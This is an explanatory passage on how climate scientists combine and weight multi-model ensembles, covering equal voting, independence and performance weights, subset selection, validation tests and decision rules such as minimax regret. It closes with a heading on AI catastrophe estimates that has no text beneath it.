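mean of (mᵢ − x)² = mean of (mᵢ − M)² + (M − x)².

The left side is the models' mean squared error. The first term on the right measures how much the models differ and can't be negative, so the squared error of their average, (M − x)², is never larger than their mean squared error. The four models that put a town's July temperature at 14, 15, 17 and 18 °C, when the observed value was 15.6 °C, have a mean squared error of 2.66. Their average, 16 °C, has a squared error of 0.16.

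A single model can still be more accurate than the average. If the town's temperature had been 14.2 °C, the first model would have been off by 0.2 °C and the average by 1.8 °C. But the best model changes with the place, the season and the quantity being predicted, and is hard to pick in advance. Over many cases, the average is usually more accurate than any individual model.

This argument supports averaging but doesn't favour equal weights. The same inequality holds for any positive weights that add up to 1, as long as both sides use them. The case for equal weights is that better ones are hard to find.

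Climate scientists agree little on what separates good models from bad ones, as Knutti and colleagues noted in their review of ways to combine projections. Weather forecasters can check a forecast the next day, and seasonal forecasters can re-run their models for 20 to 40 past years. But by the time anyone can check a projection for 2080, modeling groups will have replaced the model that made it. Researchers therefore have to score models on past climate, often using observations that the groups already used to tune them. Weigel adds that a rule for clouds that works today may fail in a warmer world, and that processes with little effect now, such as carbon cycle feedbacks, may matter a great deal later. Many studies have found only a weak relation between how well models simulate the present and what they project.

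Bad weights can also increase an ensemble's error more than good weights reduce it. Suppose two models have independent errors with variances of 1 and 2.25, and a researcher wants to weight them by accuracy.

| Weights on the better and worse model | Error variance of the average |
|---|---|
| Equal: 0.50 and 0.50 | 0.81 |
| Best possible: 0.69 and 0.31 | 0.69 |
| The same weights the wrong way round: 0.31 and 0.69 | 1.17 |

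Compared with equal weights, the best weights reduce the variance by 0.12, and the reversed weights raise it by 0.36. With two models, the increase is always three times the reduction, because the extra variance grows with the square of the distance from the best weights, and the reversed weights are twice as far from them as equal weights are. Someone who guesses which model is better therefore has to be right more than three times in four to reduce the variance on average.

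In *Risks of model weighting in multi-model climate projections*, Weigel, Knutti and colleagues (2010) also found, using a simplified model of climate change, that wrong weights could lose more information than the best weights would gain, particularly where natural variability is high. Weigel describes the same risk in a test of two seasonal forecasting systems over 40 past summers. The equal-weight average did better than either system, and weights fitted to all 40 years improved it further, but weights fitted to fewer than 20 years did worse than equal ones. Climate modellers have only one record of a warming planet to fit weights to. Weigel and colleagues don't rule out useful weights, but they consider equal ones safer and more transparent for many purposes. For regional climate models, Christensen, Kjellström and colleagues (2010), in *Assigning relative weights to regional climate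 models*, found no compelling evidence that performance weights described average climate better than equal weights.

### The case against

Knutti (2010), in *The end of model democracy?*, compares the problem to planning a garden party. The host reads a forecast in the newspaper, asks the farmer next door and looks at the sky. The host may trust one of these more than another because of past experience, and has no reason to count them equally. A second newspaper would add little, because all the newspapers take their forecasts from a few weather models. (The title phrase came from Vladimir Kattsov, who used it at an IPCC meeting in 2006.)

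The fullest argument is in a later paper by Knutti, Sedláček and colleagues (2017), in *A climate model projection weighting scheme accounting for performance and interdependence*. They say that equal voting assumes four things:

- the models are reasonably independent;
- they are equally plausible;
- they are distributed around reality;
- the range of their projections represents the uncertainty.

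They argue that, strictly speaking, none of these assumptions holds. The second fails most visibly in the Arctic. Some models simulate almost no September sea ice in the present, and others project more ice in 2100 than satellites observe today. Researchers often get around such errors by using only the change that a model projects from its own starting point, but that doesn't work here because a model with no ice left can't lose any.

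Equal voting is also less neutral than it sounds. An analyst who uses only the newest CMIP phase gives every older model a weight of zero, and Knutti points out that this is often done without justification. A centre that submits three versions of its model gets three votes. Weigel recommends equal weights for many purposes, but accepts that one vote per model doesn't produce truly equal weights when models share code and data.

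Knutti and colleagues argue that wrong weights do little harm when there are many models. If the observations used for scoring are unrelated to the projection, the weights are effectively random, and random weights have little effect on a large ensemble. Suppose 30 models have errors with a variance of 1 and a correlation of 0.3. The equal-weight average has an error variance of 0.323, which rises to 0.347 if a researcher discards half the models at random. This increase is far smaller than in the two-model example.

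Knutti warned in 2010 that weighting schemes which discount extreme models and reward agreement will produce overconfident projections, and will favour models that resemble one another even if the resemblance comes from a shared error. An outlying model may be the only one that represents some process correctly.

One way to reduce these problems is to weight models for a specific question. Drawing on the philosopher Wendy Parker, Knutti and colleagues suggest asking which models are adequate for predicting a certain quantity rather than which model is best. A model could then have a high weight for Arctic ice and a low one for the Indian monsoon. This requires researchers to know which observations are relevant to the question. Where they don't know, Knutti and colleagues accept that equal voting may be the safest choice.

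### One vote per institution or per family

Some researchers give an equal vote to each modelling centre rather than to each model. Martin Leduc and colleagues proposed this in 2016 as "institutional democracy", in which a centre's models share its vote. The rule is easy to apply, needs no observations and stops a centre from gaining influence by submitting more versions of its models.

But an institution is only a rough guide to a model's lineage. The five CMIP6 models that use the same Met Office atmosphere come from Britain, South Korea and Australia, so their shared atmosphere would still get three votes. The rule can also merge models that differ. Merrifield and colleagues' distance measure places the American model GFDL-CM3 closer to other CMIP5 models than to two later models from its own laboratory, which use an older version of the atmosphere program.

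Family voting follows the code more closely. Kuma and colleagues proposed giving each family in their genealogy the same total weight. The CCM family has 32 of the 103 entries in their CMIP6 table, so it would get 31% of the vote if every entry counted equally. Because there are 12 families, family voting would reduce that to 8.3%. Each CCM model's share would fall from about 1% to 0.26%, while a model with no relatives would get the full 8.3%, 32 times as much.

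This may overcorrect, since CCM models vary widely in their sensitivity to carbon dioxide. Kuma and colleagues therefore also proposed ancestry weights, which account for a model's position in the family tree.

Merrifield and colleagues group models into families by the similarity of their output. Their "one family, one vote" rule lowered the median climate sensitivity of CMIP6 from 3.87 to 3.44 °C. The CMIP6 sensitivities form two clusters, and the rule shrinks the upper one. It also thins out the low end, where the only two models below 2 °C are related and come from the same Russian centre.

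A rule that makes models in the same family share a vote also needs a boundary for each family. Of two almost identical models, one can fall just inside the boundary and share a vote while the other falls just outside and keeps a full one.

### A weight for each model

A more gradual scheme weights each model based on how close it is to observations and to every other model. Sanderson, Wehner and Knutti (2017), in *Skill and independence weighting for multi-model assessments*, developed a version for the fourth US National Climate Assessment. The method had to be simple because many author teams had to use the same weights. The researchers wanted the result to change as little as possible when a duplicate or a poor model was added.

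The weight of model i is proportional to

exp(−Dᵢ²/σ_D²) / (1 + Σ exp(−Sᵢⱼ²/σ_S²)),

where the sum runs over all the other models j. Researchers calculate it as follows.

1. They choose diagnostics, which are quantities that they can compare with observations. Sanderson and colleagues used twelve for North America, including seasonal rainfall, humidity at different heights and the temperature of the coldest night.
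2. For each diagnostic, they calculate the root-mean-square difference between the model's map and the observed one. They scale these differences so that each diagnostic counts about equally, then combine them into one distance, D.
3. They do the same for each pair of models to get the distance between them, S.
4. They turn D into a performance weight, the top of the formula. It is 1 for a perfect match, 0.37 when D equals σ_D and 0.02 when D is twice σ_D. A simulation of Westeros, the fictional continent that Brunner (2021) uses as an example, would have a weight of practically zero.
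5. They calculate the bottom of the formula from the S values in the same way as in the count of effective models in CMIP5, with σ_S as the radius of similarity. Sanderson and colleagues call the result the model's "effective repetition". It is 1 for a model with no near neighbours and 2 for one with a single exact copy.
6. They divide the top by the bottom and rescale the results so that all the weights add up to 1.

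Suppose three models are equally close to observations, so the formula's numerator is the same for each, and the third model is far from the other two. If the first two are identical, each has an effective repetition of 2 and the third has 1, so the final weights are 0.25, 0.25 and 0.5. If the first two are σ_S apart, each has an effective repetition of 1.37, and the final weights are about 0.30, 0.30 and 0.41.

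| Distance between the first two models | Weight of each | Weight of the third |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.25 | 0.50 |
| 0.5 σ_S | 0.26 | 0.47 |
| σ_S | 0.30 | 0.41 |
| 1.5 σ_S | 0.32 | 0.36 |
| 2 σ_S | 0.33 | 0.34 |

A model's accuracy can offset the weight it loses for resembling other models. If the two identical models are at a distance of 0.5 σ_D from observations and the third is at σ_D, the weights are 0.34, 0.34 and 0.32, almost the equal vote that the scheme was meant to replace. Sanderson and colleagues saw a milder version of this effect in CMIP5, where the more accurate models tended to have more near-copies. This was one reason their weights changed the projections for North America only moderately.

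Like any measure based on similar output, the scheme can penalize accurate models for resembling one another. Knutti and colleagues thought the risk small, because most models were much further from observations than duplicates were from each other. Later versions also use different diagnostics to measure distance from observations and distance between models. For the distance between models, they use maps of average temperature and sea-level pressure in absolute terms, which modelling groups have seldom tuned. Merrifield and colleagues caution that groups may start tuning them, after which the maps could no longer be used to tell models apart.

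### How to choose the two constants

The constant σ_D sets how strict the performance weight is. A very large σ_D gives every model nearly the same weight, and a very small one gives weight to only a few. Knutti and colleagues set σ_D with a perfect-model test, which treats one model's output as if it were reality. They weighted the other models by their distance from that model in the past, then checked whether its future fell within the weighted 5–95% range. They repeated this for every model and chose 0.37, the smallest σ_D for which the future fell within the range about 90% of the time, as it should.

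Near-copies make this test too easy. If the model standing in for reality has a near-copy in the ensemble, that copy gets a high weight and predicts the model's future well, but the real climate has no near-copy. When Knutti and colleagues used only one model per institution, the test gave a σ_D of 0.57, which would make the projected ranges about 20% wider. They kept the lower value and suggested that the higher one might be too cautious. The models resemble each other more than any of them resembles the real planet, so the wider range seems safer.

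In *Reduced global warming from CMIP6 projections when weighting models by performance*, Brunner, Pendergrass and colleagues (2020) applied the scheme, by then called ClimWIP ("climate model weighting by independence and performance"), to global warming. They looked for the smallest σ_D at which 80% of the stand-in realities fell within the weighted 10–90% range. This value varied from 0.35 to 0.58 depending on the emissions scenario and period, so they used the mean, 0.43.

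The constant σ_S sets how close two models have to be to count as related. If it is tiny, every model counts as independent, and if it is huge, every model counts as a copy of all the others. The independence weights are equal in both cases, so a useful value lies in between. Brunner and colleagues arrived at 0.54 using repeated runs of single models. These runs are known copies that differ only through natural variability, so the distances between them show what should count as close.

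They then checked the weights by adding a duplicate. When they entered one run of the Japanese model MIROC6, which has no close relatives, as a new model, the weight of the original fell by almost half and no other model's weight changed. When they did the same with the German model MPI-ESM1-2-HR, its weight fell by only about 20%, roughly what the formula gives for a model that already has an effective repetition of four. Several other models also lost weight, and all but one of them shared components with MPI-ESM1-2-HR.

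### What the weights do to projections

Knutti and colleagues applied the scheme to Arctic sea ice in September, when its extent is smallest. They scored CMIP3 and CMIP5 models on four diagnostics for 1980–2013: the average extent of September ice, its trend, the average temperature in each month, and the year-to-year variability of temperature. Under an intermediate emissions scenario, the unweighted models' projections varied too widely to be very informative. The weighted ensemble projected a nearly ice-free September by 2100, with a 5–95% range from zero to about 4 million km². It also projected up to 2 °C more warming in the central Arctic than the unweighted ensemble. When they weighted the models by one diagnostic at a time, the projected ice decline was either faster than in the unweighted ensemble or about the same.

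There is a physical reason to trust the direction of this result. Melting ice exposes darker water, which absorbs more sunlight and melts more ice, so a model in which this effect was strong in the past will probably lose ice quickly in future. But some CMIP5 models matched the observed ice loss only by warming the whole planet too much, and that error would raise their score on Arctic ice. Knutti and colleagues recommend combining several diagnostics partly to avoid such accidental matches. Two of their four diagnostics were about ice and two were about temperature.

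The weights that Brunner and colleagues calculated for 33 CMIP6 models reduced the projected global warming. The first two rows of the table show warming from 1995–2014 to 2081–2100. The likely range has a probability of about two in three.

| Quantity | Equal weights (°C) | Weighted (°C) | Weighted likely range (°C) | Change in width of range |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Warming, very high emissions | 4.1 | 3.7 | 3.1–4.6 | −13% |
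| Warming, low emissions | 1.1 | 1.0 | 0.7–1.4 | −24% |
| Transient climate response | 2.0 | 1.9 | 1.6–2.2 | −38% |

Almost all of the narrowing came from the top of the range, because the models that warm most had low performance weights. The best-scoring model, GFDL-ESM4, received about four times an equal share of the weight, while the three worst, including Canada's CanESM5, received less than a twentieth of an equal share. For most models, the independence weight changed the result much less than the performance weight did. The main exception was MIROC6, which rose from below an equal share to above it because it resembled no other model.

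Half of each model's performance score came from its warming trend over 1980–2014. Gyuleva's team at ETH Zurich later found that natural variability had reduced warming over almost the same period, so the weights may have penalized the hotter models too much.

Rainfall and storms are harder to weight than global temperature. Collins (2017), in *Still weighting to break the model democracy*, a commentary on the sea-ice paper, points out that models have large biases in present-day rainfall, some of which all models share. Positive weights that add up to 1 can't correct a large shared bias, because a weighted average always lies between the lowest and highest models. If every model is too wet, the weighted average will be too.

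### Weights from correlated errors

Bishop and Abramowitz proposed a different method in 2013, which uses correlations between models' errors and no distances between models. They look for the combination of models with the smallest error against an observed record. If A is the table of covariances between the models' errors, the best weights are

w = A⁻¹1 / (1ᵀA⁻¹1),

where 1 is a column of ones and the division makes the weights add up to 1.

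If the errors of the first two of the three equally accurate models have a correlation of r, and neither model's errors are correlated with the third's, the formula gives the first two a weight of 1/(3 + r) each and the third (1 + r)/(3 + r). If the first two have identical errors, r is 1 and the weights are 0.25, 0.25 and 0.5, the same as in the distance scheme. At r = 0.5 they are about 0.29, 0.29 and 0.43.

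The methods give different results when two accurate models resemble each other but err in opposite directions. A distance scheme may treat them as near-copies. But r is negative for this pair, and at r = −0.5 the weights are 0.4, 0.4 and 0.2. The pair gains weight because its errors tend to cancel. If every pair of equally accurate models has the same correlation, the weights are all equal, so an error common to the whole ensemble gives no reason to prefer one model over another.

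The weights that minimise error can be negative. If model B has the same pattern of errors as model A but twice as large, for example, then twice A minus B has no error. This combination can lie outside the range of the models, which is impossible when all the weights are positive. But a weight of −1 is hard to interpret, and the combination could produce negative rainfall. Bishop and Abramowitz therefore transform the models' outputs so that all the weights are positive and the ensemble's variance matches the natural variability in observations. They call the results "replicate Earths", because each is supposed to behave like another possible history of the same planet.

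Sanderson and colleagues decided against this method for the US assessment. The transformed outputs no longer obey physical laws such as the conservation of mass and energy, and the author teams would have found them hard to explain to the public. The method reduced the average error by 30% compared with a simple average, but largely by correcting present-day biases, so it is unclear how much it improves projections of change.

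Grusdt, Perrette and Robinson (2026), in *On combining climate models into weighted ensembles*, distinguish methods that score each model separately from methods that score the weighted average as a whole. ClimWIP scores models separately, so it needs an additional term to deal with copies. When a method scores the average, two identical models affect the result only through the sum of their weights, so a copy gains no extra influence from the comparison with observations. Grusdt and colleagues say independence weights are then arguably unnecessary.

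The copies can still gain influence through the prior, the distribution of weights that the researcher assumes before seeing the observations. If the prior gives every named model the same expected weight, two copies together start with twice the expected weight of one model. If the observations constrain the weights only weakly, much of that advantage will remain.

The prior also affects the stated uncertainty, as Grusdt and colleagues show with 38 artificial models. If the prior makes every set of weights equally likely, which is a natural choice, nearly all the sets average over many models. Their averages therefore cluster tightly around the plain average, with a standard deviation only about 16% of the models' own. Grusdt and colleagues prefer a prior that allows more uneven weights, which raises the figure to about 71%. Someone who used the first prior without noticing this effect could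 report a very narrow range that had little to do with the observations.

### Choosing a few models instead

Many users can't run all the models. A group that wants detailed projections for one region, for example, may have enough computing time to use only three or five global models as input, so it has to give every other model a weight of zero.

Merrifield and colleagues built a tool for this called ClimSIPS, which stands for "climate model selection by independence, performance, and spread". The user decides how many models to select and how much each of the three properties matters. The program then goes through every possible combination and picks the one with the lowest cost:

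cost = (1 − α − β) × distance from observations − α × distance between the models − β × spread of their projections.

The program standardizes the terms for performance, independence and spread so that they are comparable. The user sets the weight on independence, α, and the weight on spread, β, and the remaining weight goes to performance. Spread is how far apart the models' projected changes in temperature and rainfall are, so a high β favours a set of models with very different projections.

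For summers in central Europe, Merrifield and colleagues selected three of 34 CMIP6 models, which allows 5,984 combinations. The answer depended heavily on the priorities:

| Only priority | Models selected |
|---|---|
| Performance | AWI-CM-1-1-MR, HadGEM3-GC31-MM, MPI-ESM1-2-HR |
| Independence | MIROC-ES2L, FGOALS-g3, KIOST-ESM |
| Spread | UKESM1-0-LL, E3SM-1-1, FGOALS-g3 |

Two of the three best performers, AWI-CM-1-1-MR and MPI-ESM1-2-HR, use the same atmosphere program, so selecting on accuracy alone would give something closer to two models than three. Across all settings of α and β, 37 different sets ranked best at least once. Merrifield and colleagues recommend 15 of them, after excluding sets that contain two members of one family, a model from the bottom third for performance, or two models with similar projections for the region.

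A set of models chosen for their spread is useful for testing whether a flood defence or a crop plan would hold up in very different climates. It can't show how likely each climate is, because the user picked the models for being far apart. Three models that span the range of CMIP6 also share its limits, such as leaving out any future that no modelling group has simulated.

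## Do weighted ensembles predict better?

Researchers can't directly check whether weights improve projections for future decades. They can test a weighting method on a simulated planet whose future they know, or on real observations they set aside when choosing the weights. Such tests have found clear gains for average climate but very small ones for how much the climate will change.

### The perfect-model test

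Brunner and colleagues used a perfect-model test to decide how strict their performance weights should be. The same test can show whether weighting helps at all. Abramowitz and colleagues describe the steps:

1. Remove one model from the ensemble and treat its output as if it were observations of the real planet.
2. Weight the remaining models, or select some of them, using only the historical part of that output.
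3. Use the result to predict the removed model's future, which its modelling group has already simulated.
4. Compare the error with that of the equally weighted ensemble or, for a selection, with a random set of the same size.
5. Repeat the procedure until every model has stood in for reality, then combine the results.

The test's weakness is that the model standing in for reality may be related to the models predicting it. Suppose an ensemble has four models, and the researchers give all the weight to the one that best matches past warming.

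| Model | Past warming (°C) | Future warming (°C) |
|---|---|---|
| A | 1.0 | 4.0 |
| Near-copy of A | 1.0 | 4.1 |
| B | 0.8 | 2.5 |
| C | 1.2 | 3.0 |

When A stands in for reality, its near-copy gets all the weight and predicts A's future to within 0.1 °C. The equal-weight average of the other three models is 3.2 °C, which is off by 0.8 °C, so weighting seems to work very well. If the researchers remove the near-copy, B and C get equal weight because they are equally far from A's past. The weighted prediction is then 2.75 °C, the same as the equal-weight average, so weighting no longer improves the prediction.

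Abramowitz and colleagues therefore advise removing obvious duplicates first. They point out that the test is most informative when the models resemble one another about as much as they resemble the real planet.

Removing duplicates doesn't help with errors that all the models share, because the model standing in for the real climate has those errors too. In nearly all CMIP simulations, the eastern tropical Pacific warms too fast relative to the west. A weighting method could predict this pattern correctly for every stand-in model and still be wrong about the real Pacific. Abramowitz and colleagues conclude that passing the test is necessary but not sufficient for trusting the weights.

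### Tests on held-back observations

Researchers can test the weights without using a model as a stand-in for reality by splitting the observed record. For example, they can fit the weights to observations from 1950–1990 and check the predictions against those from 1991–2020. Real observations reflect whatever the models miss, so this test can expose an error the models share.

But high-quality observations for most purposes cover only 60 years or less, according to Abramowitz and colleagues, and greenhouse gases and aerosols affected the climate differently in those years than they will later this century. Fitting the weights also requires enough data. A rough rule for simple regression is ten data points per model, so an ensemble of 30 models would need about 300. Neighbouring points on a map provide largely similar information, which makes it harder to judge how many are needed.

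Jiang and colleagues weighted 37 CMIP6 models by their fit to global temperatures from 2016 to 2024. When they used the weights to reconstruct 1961–2014, most of the observed temperatures fell inside the predicted ranges. They also fitted weights to data ending in 2018, 2019, 2020 or 2021 and predicted the years up to 2024, again with good results. The shortest of these fits used three years of temperatures to weight 37 models, and no forward prediction reached more than six years ahead.

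These tests suggest the ranges were wide enough, but they don't show that unequal weights predicted better than equal ones would have. The choice of method matters more later in the century. For 2100, Jiang and colleagues project a median warming of 2.67 °C, with a 90% range of 2.12 to 3.34 °C. When they put the IPCC's estimate of warming per tonne of carbon dioxide into the same equation, they got 2.39 °C, with a range of 1.73 to 3.16 °C. Six years of observations is too short a record to show which projection is more accurate.

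Grusdt and colleagues weighted 38 CMIP6 models by climate sensitivity, using the range that Sherwood and colleagues had estimated from other evidence. They then compared the weighted average with observed global temperatures for 1950–2014. Its total error was only 0.4% lower than the unweighted average's. They had expected a small difference, since past warming depends much less on climate sensitivity than warming by 2100 does. For the same reason, the comparison provides little evidence about whether the weights will improve projections.

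### Choosing the best models can be worse than choosing at random

A researcher who wants a small ensemble might rank the models against observations and keep the best. Herger, Abramowitz and colleagues (2018), in *Selecting a climate model subset to optimise key ensemble properties*, compared this approach with two others. They had 81 runs of 38 CMIP5 models from 21 institutes, and they scored each set of runs by how far its average was from observed maps of temperature or rainfall over land for 1956–2013. For every possible ensemble size, they built:

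- a ranked ensemble, containing the runs with the smallest individual errors;
- 100 random ensembles;
- an optimal ensemble, whose average had the smallest error of any set of that size.

There are about 2 × 10²³ ways to choose 40 runs from 81, so they found the optimal sets with a mathematical optimization program instead of trying every combination.

The ranked ensemble sometimes did worse than the random ones did on average, for both temperature and rainfall and with several observational records. For temperature, the ranked ensemble's error rose as the ensemble grew from one run to four, because several of the top runs came from a single model, MPI-ESM.

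Averaging models reduces error when their individual errors cancel. Suppose the two best models are both 1 °C too warm in some region and a third is 1.2 °C too cold. The average of the two best is still 1 °C too warm, but the average of one of them and the third is only 0.1 °C too cold. Selecting the models that perform best individually tends to pick closely related ones, whose errors don't cancel. A random selection is more likely to include models from different families.

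The optimal temperature ensembles had only 6 to 10 runs, and their error was 10–20% lower than the error of the average of all 81 runs. For rainfall, an ensemble of about 12 runs improved on the full average by about 12%.

Removing copies of models, a simple correction for dependence, can make an ensemble average less accurate. The average of one run per institute often had a larger error than the average of all 81 runs. According to Herger and colleagues, this is probably because the better CMIP5 models had more copies and so already had more weight in the full average.

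All of these scores used the same observations that were used to select the subsets. Herger and colleagues then ran perfect-model tests with one run from each of the 21 institutes. They treated each run in turn as the real climate, chose the subset of the other runs that best matched its past, and checked that subset against its future.

| What the subset had to predict | What the subset was chosen to match | Gain over equal weights |
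|---|---|---|
| Average temperature at each place, 2071–2100 | Average temperature, 1956–2013 | Almost as large as in the past period |
| Temperature trend at each place, 2006–2100 | Trend, 1956–2013 | Quickly disappeared |
| Change in temperature from 2006–2035 to 2071–2100 | Average temperature or trend, 1956–2013 | Hardly any |

The gain for average temperature lasts because the models' biases persist. A model that is 2 °C too warm in some region today will probably be too warm there in 2080, so biases that cancel now will mostly cancel then. When researchers look only at the change from each model's own starting point, the bias is subtracted out and nearly all of the gain disappears.

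This selection method may still help people who feed climate projections into a crop or river model, because the result depends on actual temperatures and rainfall. It helps very little in estimating how much warmer the world will get. Subsets chosen on average temperature gave slightly wider ranges than necessary, while small subsets chosen on trends gave ranges that were too narrow.

These tests used CMIP5 models and observations up to 2013. Herger and colleagues expected selection to become more useful as models improve and observed trends get stronger. Warming since 2013 may have strengthened the case for using trends, but natural variability can still distort weights based on a few decades of observations.

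### Copies in a weighted average

Grusdt and colleagues tested what copies do to weights by starting with two models and repeating one of them until the ensemble contained ten copies of it. A good method should not change the other model's weight, since copies bring no new information. They ran the test on maps of average temperature for 1980–2014, using three pairs of models:

- Two artificial models with identical average errors. One was perfect in the Eastern Hemisphere and had random errors in the Western, and the other had the same errors the other way round.
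- Two artificial models with separate random errors everywhere.
- Two real CMIP6 models, AWI-CM-1-1-MR and CESM2-WACCM.

Scoring each model alone gave each copy the same score as its original, so the other model's weight fell from about 1/2 to about 1/11, and the copied model's total weight rose to about 91%. Scoring the weighted average as a whole kept the other model's weight at about 1/2 and split the rest among the copies.

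In the second method, Grusdt and colleagues generate many possible sets of weights. For an ensemble that included AWI-CM-1-1-MR once and CESM2-WACCM twice, the weights of the two CESM2-WACCM copies varied widely from set to set, but when one was high the other was low. The observations constrained only the sum of these two weights, so separate independence weights may be unnecessary.

The experiment favoured this result in two ways. The copies were exact, whereas related climate models usually share only some components. The scoring also treated the error at each map point as separate evidence, so a great deal of data outweighed the prior. When the only evidence is an estimate of climate sensitivity, copies can keep much of the extra share the prior gives them, so independence weights could still be useful.

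### How much of the narrowing comes from the data?

Weighted ensembles usually have narrower ranges than unweighted ones. Averaging narrows a range by itself, as Grusdt and colleagues showed with their artificial models, so a narrower range doesn't necessarily mean that the observations have reduced the uncertainty.

They also measured the effect in global warming projections from the 38 CMIP6 models under very high emissions. They first calculated the range that the prior weights produced, before using any evidence about climate sensitivity. The unweighted 90% range was 1.26 to 1.56 times as wide as that range, and 1.36 times as wide on average. Averaging alone had therefore removed about a quarter of the width, so only narrowing beyond this reflects the evidence.

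This was with the prior that they prefer. With the one that makes every set of weights equally likely, the range was extremely narrow and almost the same before and after they used the evidence. They recommend that researchers who use this method report two checks:

- **Projections with the prior weights.** Showing these beside the final projections lets readers see how much of the narrowing came from the data.
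- **A prior predictive check.** Researchers should show that the averages produced by the prior weights cover most of the models' range for the quantity used in scoring. If they don't, the prior has ruled out some possibilities before the evidence could count for or against them.

Another option is to mix the models' predictions instead of averaging them. In a mixture, a model with a weight of 0.2 supplies a fifth of the predicted outcomes, so the hottest and coolest results remain possible. Jiang and colleagues start from such a mixture. Grusdt and colleagues think mixtures may represent the uncertainty better but leave a full comparison to future work.

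### What testing can't settle

Scoring the average only partly solves the problem of penalizing accurate models for agreeing. Agreement between models that work in different ways is more informative than agreement between copies, but Grusdt and colleagues acknowledge that neither of the approaches they compare accounts for how the models produce their results.

The weights also depend on which variables and observations the researchers choose. Herger and colleagues found that the best subsets for temperature and rainfall had rather different members. They also got quite different subsets from two temperature records that are the same over land, one of which also covers the ocean. In later work on Australian rainfall, described by Australia's ARC Centre of Excellence for Climate Extremes, Herger's team found that optimizing an ensemble for one variable made it worse for others and made its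 ranges too narrow. Optimizing for several variables separately and merging the results improved both the accuracy and the ranges.

Grusdt and colleagues reached a different conclusion in an artificial example with two models and two variables. The weighted average had a total error of 0.21 when they fitted both variables together, 0.23 when they fitted each variable separately and averaged the weights, and 0.25 with equal weights. But they scored the weights on the same data they used to fit them, which gave the joint fit an advantage, and they did not test the ranges in this example. They also warn that overlapping variables cause the same problem as copied models. If three of five variables are closely related measures of temperature, a model that simulates temperature well gets credit for it three times.

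Weighting cannot add a possibility that every model omits, such as a cloud response to warming that no group has programmed, whichever variables are used to set the weights.

The IPCC acknowledged in its 2021 report that, despite some progress, no universal, robust method for weighting an ensemble of projections was available. In *Credible Discourse on Climate Policy*, the economist Manski (2026) cites this statement as a difficulty for policymakers who rely on the models, and he proposes to stop combining them.

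### Choosing a policy without weights

A government can compare policies without deciding which climate model is right or how probable each one is. It can work out how each policy would turn out under each model, then look for a policy that does reasonably well under all of them. Manski, Sanstad and DeCanio (2021), in *Addressing Partial Identification in Climate Modeling and Policy Analysis*, proposed doing this with a rule called minimax regret, and Manski was still arguing for it in 2026.

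The regret of a policy under a given model is the difference between its result and the best result that any available policy could achieve if that model were right. Manski (2026), in *Coping with Inductive Risk When Theories Are Underdetermined*, writes the rule as

min over policies c of max over models s of [max over policies d of w(d, s) − w(c, s)],

where w(c, s) is the welfare that policy c produces if model s is right. The planner finds the largest regret of each policy and chooses the policy for which it is smallest.

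Suppose a planner has two climate models and two policies. Moderate emission cuts cost 1% of world income and deep cuts cost 5%. To each policy's cost, the planner adds the climate damage that each model predicts under that policy.

| Policy | Total cost if the low-warming model is right | Total cost if the high-warming model is right |
|---|---|---|
| Moderate cuts | 1 + 2 = 3% | 1 + 8 = 9% |
| Deep cuts | 5 + 1 = 6% | 5 + 2 = 7% |

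If the low-warming model is right, moderate cuts are best, and deep cuts have a regret of 6 − 3 = 3. If the high-warming model is right, deep cuts are best, and moderate cuts have a regret of 9 − 7 = 2. The largest regret is 2 for moderate cuts and 3 for deep cuts, so a planner who follows the rule chooses moderate cuts.

A planner following the maximin rule, which compares only the worst possible cost of each option, would choose deep cuts because 7% is less than 9%. The rule ignores how much the planner would lose if deep cuts turned out to be unnecessary.

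Equal weights also favour moderate cuts here, with an average cost of 6% against 6.5%. With two models and two policies, equal weights and minimax regret always give the same answer, because both compare the two regrets. Adding a copy of a model can make them differ. If another centre submits a near-copy of the high-warming model, the average cost becomes 7% for moderate cuts and about 6.7% for deep cuts, so equal weights now favour deep cuts. The largest regrets are still 2 and 3, so minimax regret still favours moderate cuts. Because copies don't affect minimax regret, the planner doesn't need to measure how closely the models are related.

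A planner can sometimes split the choice, as in Manski's example of a doctor or health agency that can give some patients one treatment and the rest another. If the costs in the climate example could be divided this way, with a share x of the world's emissions under deep cuts, the regret would be 3x if the low-warming model were right and 2(1 − x) if the high-warming model were. The largest possible regret is lowest at x = 0.4, where both equal 1.2. Real climate damage depends on total emissions and probably wouldn't divide so neatly.

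But one extreme model can decide the outcome. Suppose a third model puts the total cost at 14% with moderate cuts and 9% with deep cuts. The largest regret of moderate cuts rises to 5 percentage points, and the planner switches to deep cuts, even if 30 other models disagree with the new one. Manski requires the list to contain only credible models, so someone has to decide whether the hottest CMIP6 models belong on it. Weighting schemes try to answer the same question, but here a model either has no influence or can determine the policy.

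The method also needs estimates of economic costs, which are uncertain too. DeCanio, Manski and Sanstad extended the analysis in 2022 to cover disagreement about the discount rate, which sets how much less future costs count than present ones. Manski notes that their economic model was relatively simple and left out uncertainty about future emissions, the cost of cutting them and the damage from warming. He also accepts that the rule can show only that a policy is reasonable, not that it is the best.

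### When none of the models is right

Manski acknowledges that this kind of decision theory leaves out possibilities that nobody has thought of. *Decision-making under model misspecification* (Ghirri, Marinacci and colleagues, 2026) tries to allow for some of these by separating doubt about which model is right from doubt about whether any of them is.

In their approach, each model gives probabilities for the outcomes of a policy. The planner also considers sets of probabilities that no model gives, but counts them for less the further they are from the nearest model. Written in terms of costs, the planner judges a policy by the largest value, over all sets of probabilities p, of

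expected cost under p − (1/λ) × distance from p to the nearest model.

The number λ measures how much the planner fears that the models are all wrong. When λ is close to zero, the penalty for departing from the models is so large that the planner considers only the models' probabilities.

Suppose a single model gives moderate cuts a 90% chance of costing 2% of income and a 10% chance of costing 10%, for an expected cost of 2.8%. Deep cuts cost 3% for certain, so a planner who trusts the model chooses moderate cuts. With λ = 0.2, the calculation raises the chance of the bad outcome from 10% to about 36%. After subtracting the penalty, the planner treats moderate cuts as costing about 3.7% and chooses deep cuts.

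Ghirri and colleagues applied this method to emission scenarios that the IPCC assessed. Planners who feared the models were wrong chose smaller carbon budgets and relied less on overshooting a target and returning to it later. The same method could favour smaller cuts if the worst surprises came from the cost of cutting emissions.

Ghirri and colleagues mainly measure distance by relative entropy, a standard measure of how far one set of probabilities is from another. It is infinite when p gives a positive probability to an outcome that has zero probability under the model. The planner can therefore give more weight to an outcome that is unlikely under the models, but an outcome with zero probability under every model still has no influence. The paper's general formula allows other measures of distance, which could let such outcomes count, but someone would have to decide how much.

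## Do AI catastrophe estimates that share six premises form an ensemble?

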